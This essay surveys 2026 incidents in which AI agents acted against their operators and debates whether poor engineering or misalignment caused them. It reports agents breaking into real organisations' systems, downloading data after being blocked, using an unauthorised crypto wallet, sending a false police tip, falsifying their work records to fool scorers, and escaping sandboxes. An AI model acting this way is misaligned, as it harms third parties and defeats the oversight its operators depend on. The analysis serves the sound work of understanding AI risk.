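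Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar cases. It found six, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

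The Australian case is the least well documented. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists an OpenAI research agent that in June accessed a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A statistics portal presumably holds totals rather than patients' records, and the article describes no harm to anyone. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes what may be the same incident, in which an OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data without permission from a government website that the company did not name. The site had first blocked the request. The question of whether its actions were ethical came up more than once in the model's written reasoning before it went ahead.

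OpenAI published that case in October with three others, bringing its list to 19. In one of them, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). A false tip can bring officers to an innocent person's door, so this sort of behaviour can harm people offline.

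Counts of such incidents vary widely. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and in 25 of those the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some deception. The security company Manifold lists 59. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That is about 340 in a month, so it must be counting much smaller events. The rate was slightly above its previous peak of 10.5 a day, in March, and news of the Hugging Face attack may have prompted people to report more. More people were probably using agents by August too, so the higher count doesn't show that each agent had become more dangerous.

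Present systems have done damage. But none of these disclosures mentions a death, and the stolen passwords, exposed data and weeks of repair work cost far less than £10 billion.

### Help with mass harm

The best evidence that AI could help people do mass harm concerns hacking, where GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

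Those tests measured what Astra can do, which is different from what a criminal can get it to do. OpenAI limits who may use the full hacking abilities, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and monitors how people use it. When OpenAI tried prompts designed to bypass the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's separate monitors may catch a person who keeps trying.

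Skilled hacking also does not automatically cause mass harm. Breaking into a hospital's computers does not by itself kill anyone, and defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws first. This protection may not last, though. In August OpenAI expected that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon match those that attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and no company can monitor what they do with it.

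The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

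That result counts against the claim that a chatbot could already turn a beginner into a weapon-maker in the summer of 2025. But only about four people in one group and five in the other finished, and a trial with so few finishers could miss a large effect. It also tested beginners, and trained biologists might gain either more or less from AI help. The models it tested were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, when Astra was on sale. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that the models of 2026 would help. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, produce enough of the agent and spread it, none of which the trial covered.

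### Catastrophe beyond human control

Neither the companies nor outside investigators say that any system has caused a catastrophe beyond human control, but some of them say that people have lost control. Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that OpenAI had lost a big part of its computing infrastructure to its agents. Hindustan Times reports his remark alongside the definition used by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, under which people have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That definition sets no minimum amount of harm, so it would cover an agent that nobody can stop from sending junk email.

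By that standard Russell has a good case for July, because OpenAI could hardly constrain agents when it did not know what they were doing. But after a monitoring alert on 19 July, the company began shutting down the tests, and it later locked away the model mainly responsible. It had lost control because it was not watching the agents closely enough, and it regained control once it noticed what they were doing. That would be harder with agents that hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had done extensive research on how to alter the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the records examined contained some successful falsification. The falsifications were all small and aimed at the scoring program, but an agent that can deceive a scoring program may also be able to deceive human investigators.

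Developers rate the risk from their newest models as small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, rated the risk from misalignment as "low". OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave agents very hard tasks, and they could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

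Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its three incidents, though it warns that they were separate accidents and not a controlled experiment. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models involved, recognised that its target was a real company but continued. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet was real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

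A clean test result is less reassuring when companies run agents in such numbers. Suppose an agent attacks something it shouldn't in one run out of a thousand. A company that tests it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no attack, but should expect about ten if it then runs the agent 10,000 times. Anthropic's six bad runs were about one in every 23,500 runs. The board that OpenAI's 700 attackers used began with one agent's request for help. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

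Outside evaluators are more worried than the developers' ratings might suggest. In August the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of models using social engineering (manipulating people to achieve a goal), 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself rather than for METR, called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

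Anthropic's low rating applies to a model already on sale. The company has also acknowledged possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a regulatory filing, and Evan Hubinger, who works there, wrote that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger was writing about far more capable models, so someone at Anthropic can consistently accept both his statement and the rating. That person would be saying "not yet" in the strict sense while working for a company that is building the next model.

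### The case that this was bad engineering

LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and got out because the sandboxes, the sealed-off computers where companies test them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI laboratories do not understand computer security. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face.

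Michael I. Jordan also blames "bad engineering practices". He told Cerf that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get, whereas OpenAI ran "rather stupid experiments" that let agents do anything and encouraged them. He thinks people who fear doom then turned these experiments into a story about self-aware machines.

*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October Bloomberg editorial reprinted in The Korea Times, makes the same case more mildly. It argues that the incidents resulted from faults in oversight and engineering that known security practices can reduce, that AI-assisted hackers have mostly used traditional methods faster or with more sophistication, and that newer models often do better on safety tests. It concludes that the incidents so far "argue for prudence more than panic". That prudence would still require substantial action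 from Congress, which the editorial asks to make companies disclose dangerous abilities and safety incidents in confidence, clarify who pays for harm, and fund government testing.

The companies' accounts support much of this reading. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the July tests, and believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the attack. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone online if the instructions had clearly said which systems it was allowed to attack. The company considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

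Some of the evidence fits these views less well. The editorial's point about traditional methods is true of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude used basic techniques, but OpenAI's agents found and exploited several previously unknown flaws. LeCun said that agents did what they were asked, but he left out that some of them wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined in anyway.

He could reply that a company that rewards agents only for their scores should expect this. Yoshua Bengio, who is on the other side of the debate, gives much the same explanation. He says that if a scoring program fails to notice cheating, it still rewards it, and training makes the cheating more likely next time. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

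### Why a preventable failure still counts

So both sides can agree that people's mistakes led to the incidents. Those who are worried answer that a preventable failure is still evidence of danger if nobody prevented it. Jordan's comparison with chemical engineering can also support their answer. In 1984 a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. The disaster was preventable, and several of the plant's safety systems were out of service that night, but the gas was still dangerous. The risk from a technology depends on what happens when its owners are careless, as well as on what would happen if they managed it perfectly.

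OpenAI should have been one of the safest operators, because it had money and skilled staff and was testing for dangerous abilities. If it could overlook a message board for weeks, a smaller company with the same agents could probably overlook more.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks it's enough to blame the engineers, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is close, because carelessness with a weak system causes a small accident. July's events show that companies can be careless and that agents will sometimes go to extraordinary lengths to pass a test. The damage from the next failure will depend on what the agents can do by then and what they can access.

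The two sides also disagree about whether anyone knows how to fix the fault. If ordinary security practice is enough, preparing for this danger may take only months, and waiting does little harm as long as companies do the work in that time. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Companies would then also have to train agents that do not try to get out, and Forlini notes that there is no known reliable way to do that.

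### What each side expects next

If poor engineering is the problem, companies that take ordinary precautions should have fewer and milder incidents even as their models improve, and the remaining incidents should come from careless operators. Jordan expects "other episodes", so one more breach would not refute him. If the worried side is right, agents will sometimes escape test environments that outside experts had judged secure, and will do more damage as they become more capable. Russell thinks losses of control could easily happen in financial markets as well.

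Most of the incidents disclosed since early October do not help to decide between them, because they happened before companies changed their practices. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring. Two of its later incidents were fairly small. On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload false reports of what it had found. A few weeks before OpenAI disclosed the case on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. LeCun would expect better engineering to prevent breaches of other companies, and neither report mentions one. However, OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the email scripts came from training meant to protect models against malicious instructions, in which case a precaution had created a new fault.

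A more serious case came from outside the big laboratories. On 20 October about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI and tried to get administrators' credentials, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a BleepingComputer report. Trajectory Labs said that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The researchers had asked the agents for the answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents noticed and got back to the real one.

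Jordan could fairly call that another stupid experiment. People who are worried about AI could reply that it took only an impossible task and an instruction not to stop, and that many users will eventually give an agent both.

Which side the autumn's evidence supports will not be clear for some time. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies on Manifold's list took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. At that pace, half of the incidents from late October would still be undisclosed at the new year. The list also covers only incidents that somebody made public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that OpenAI had not announced the incident and, after the report, admitted that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.
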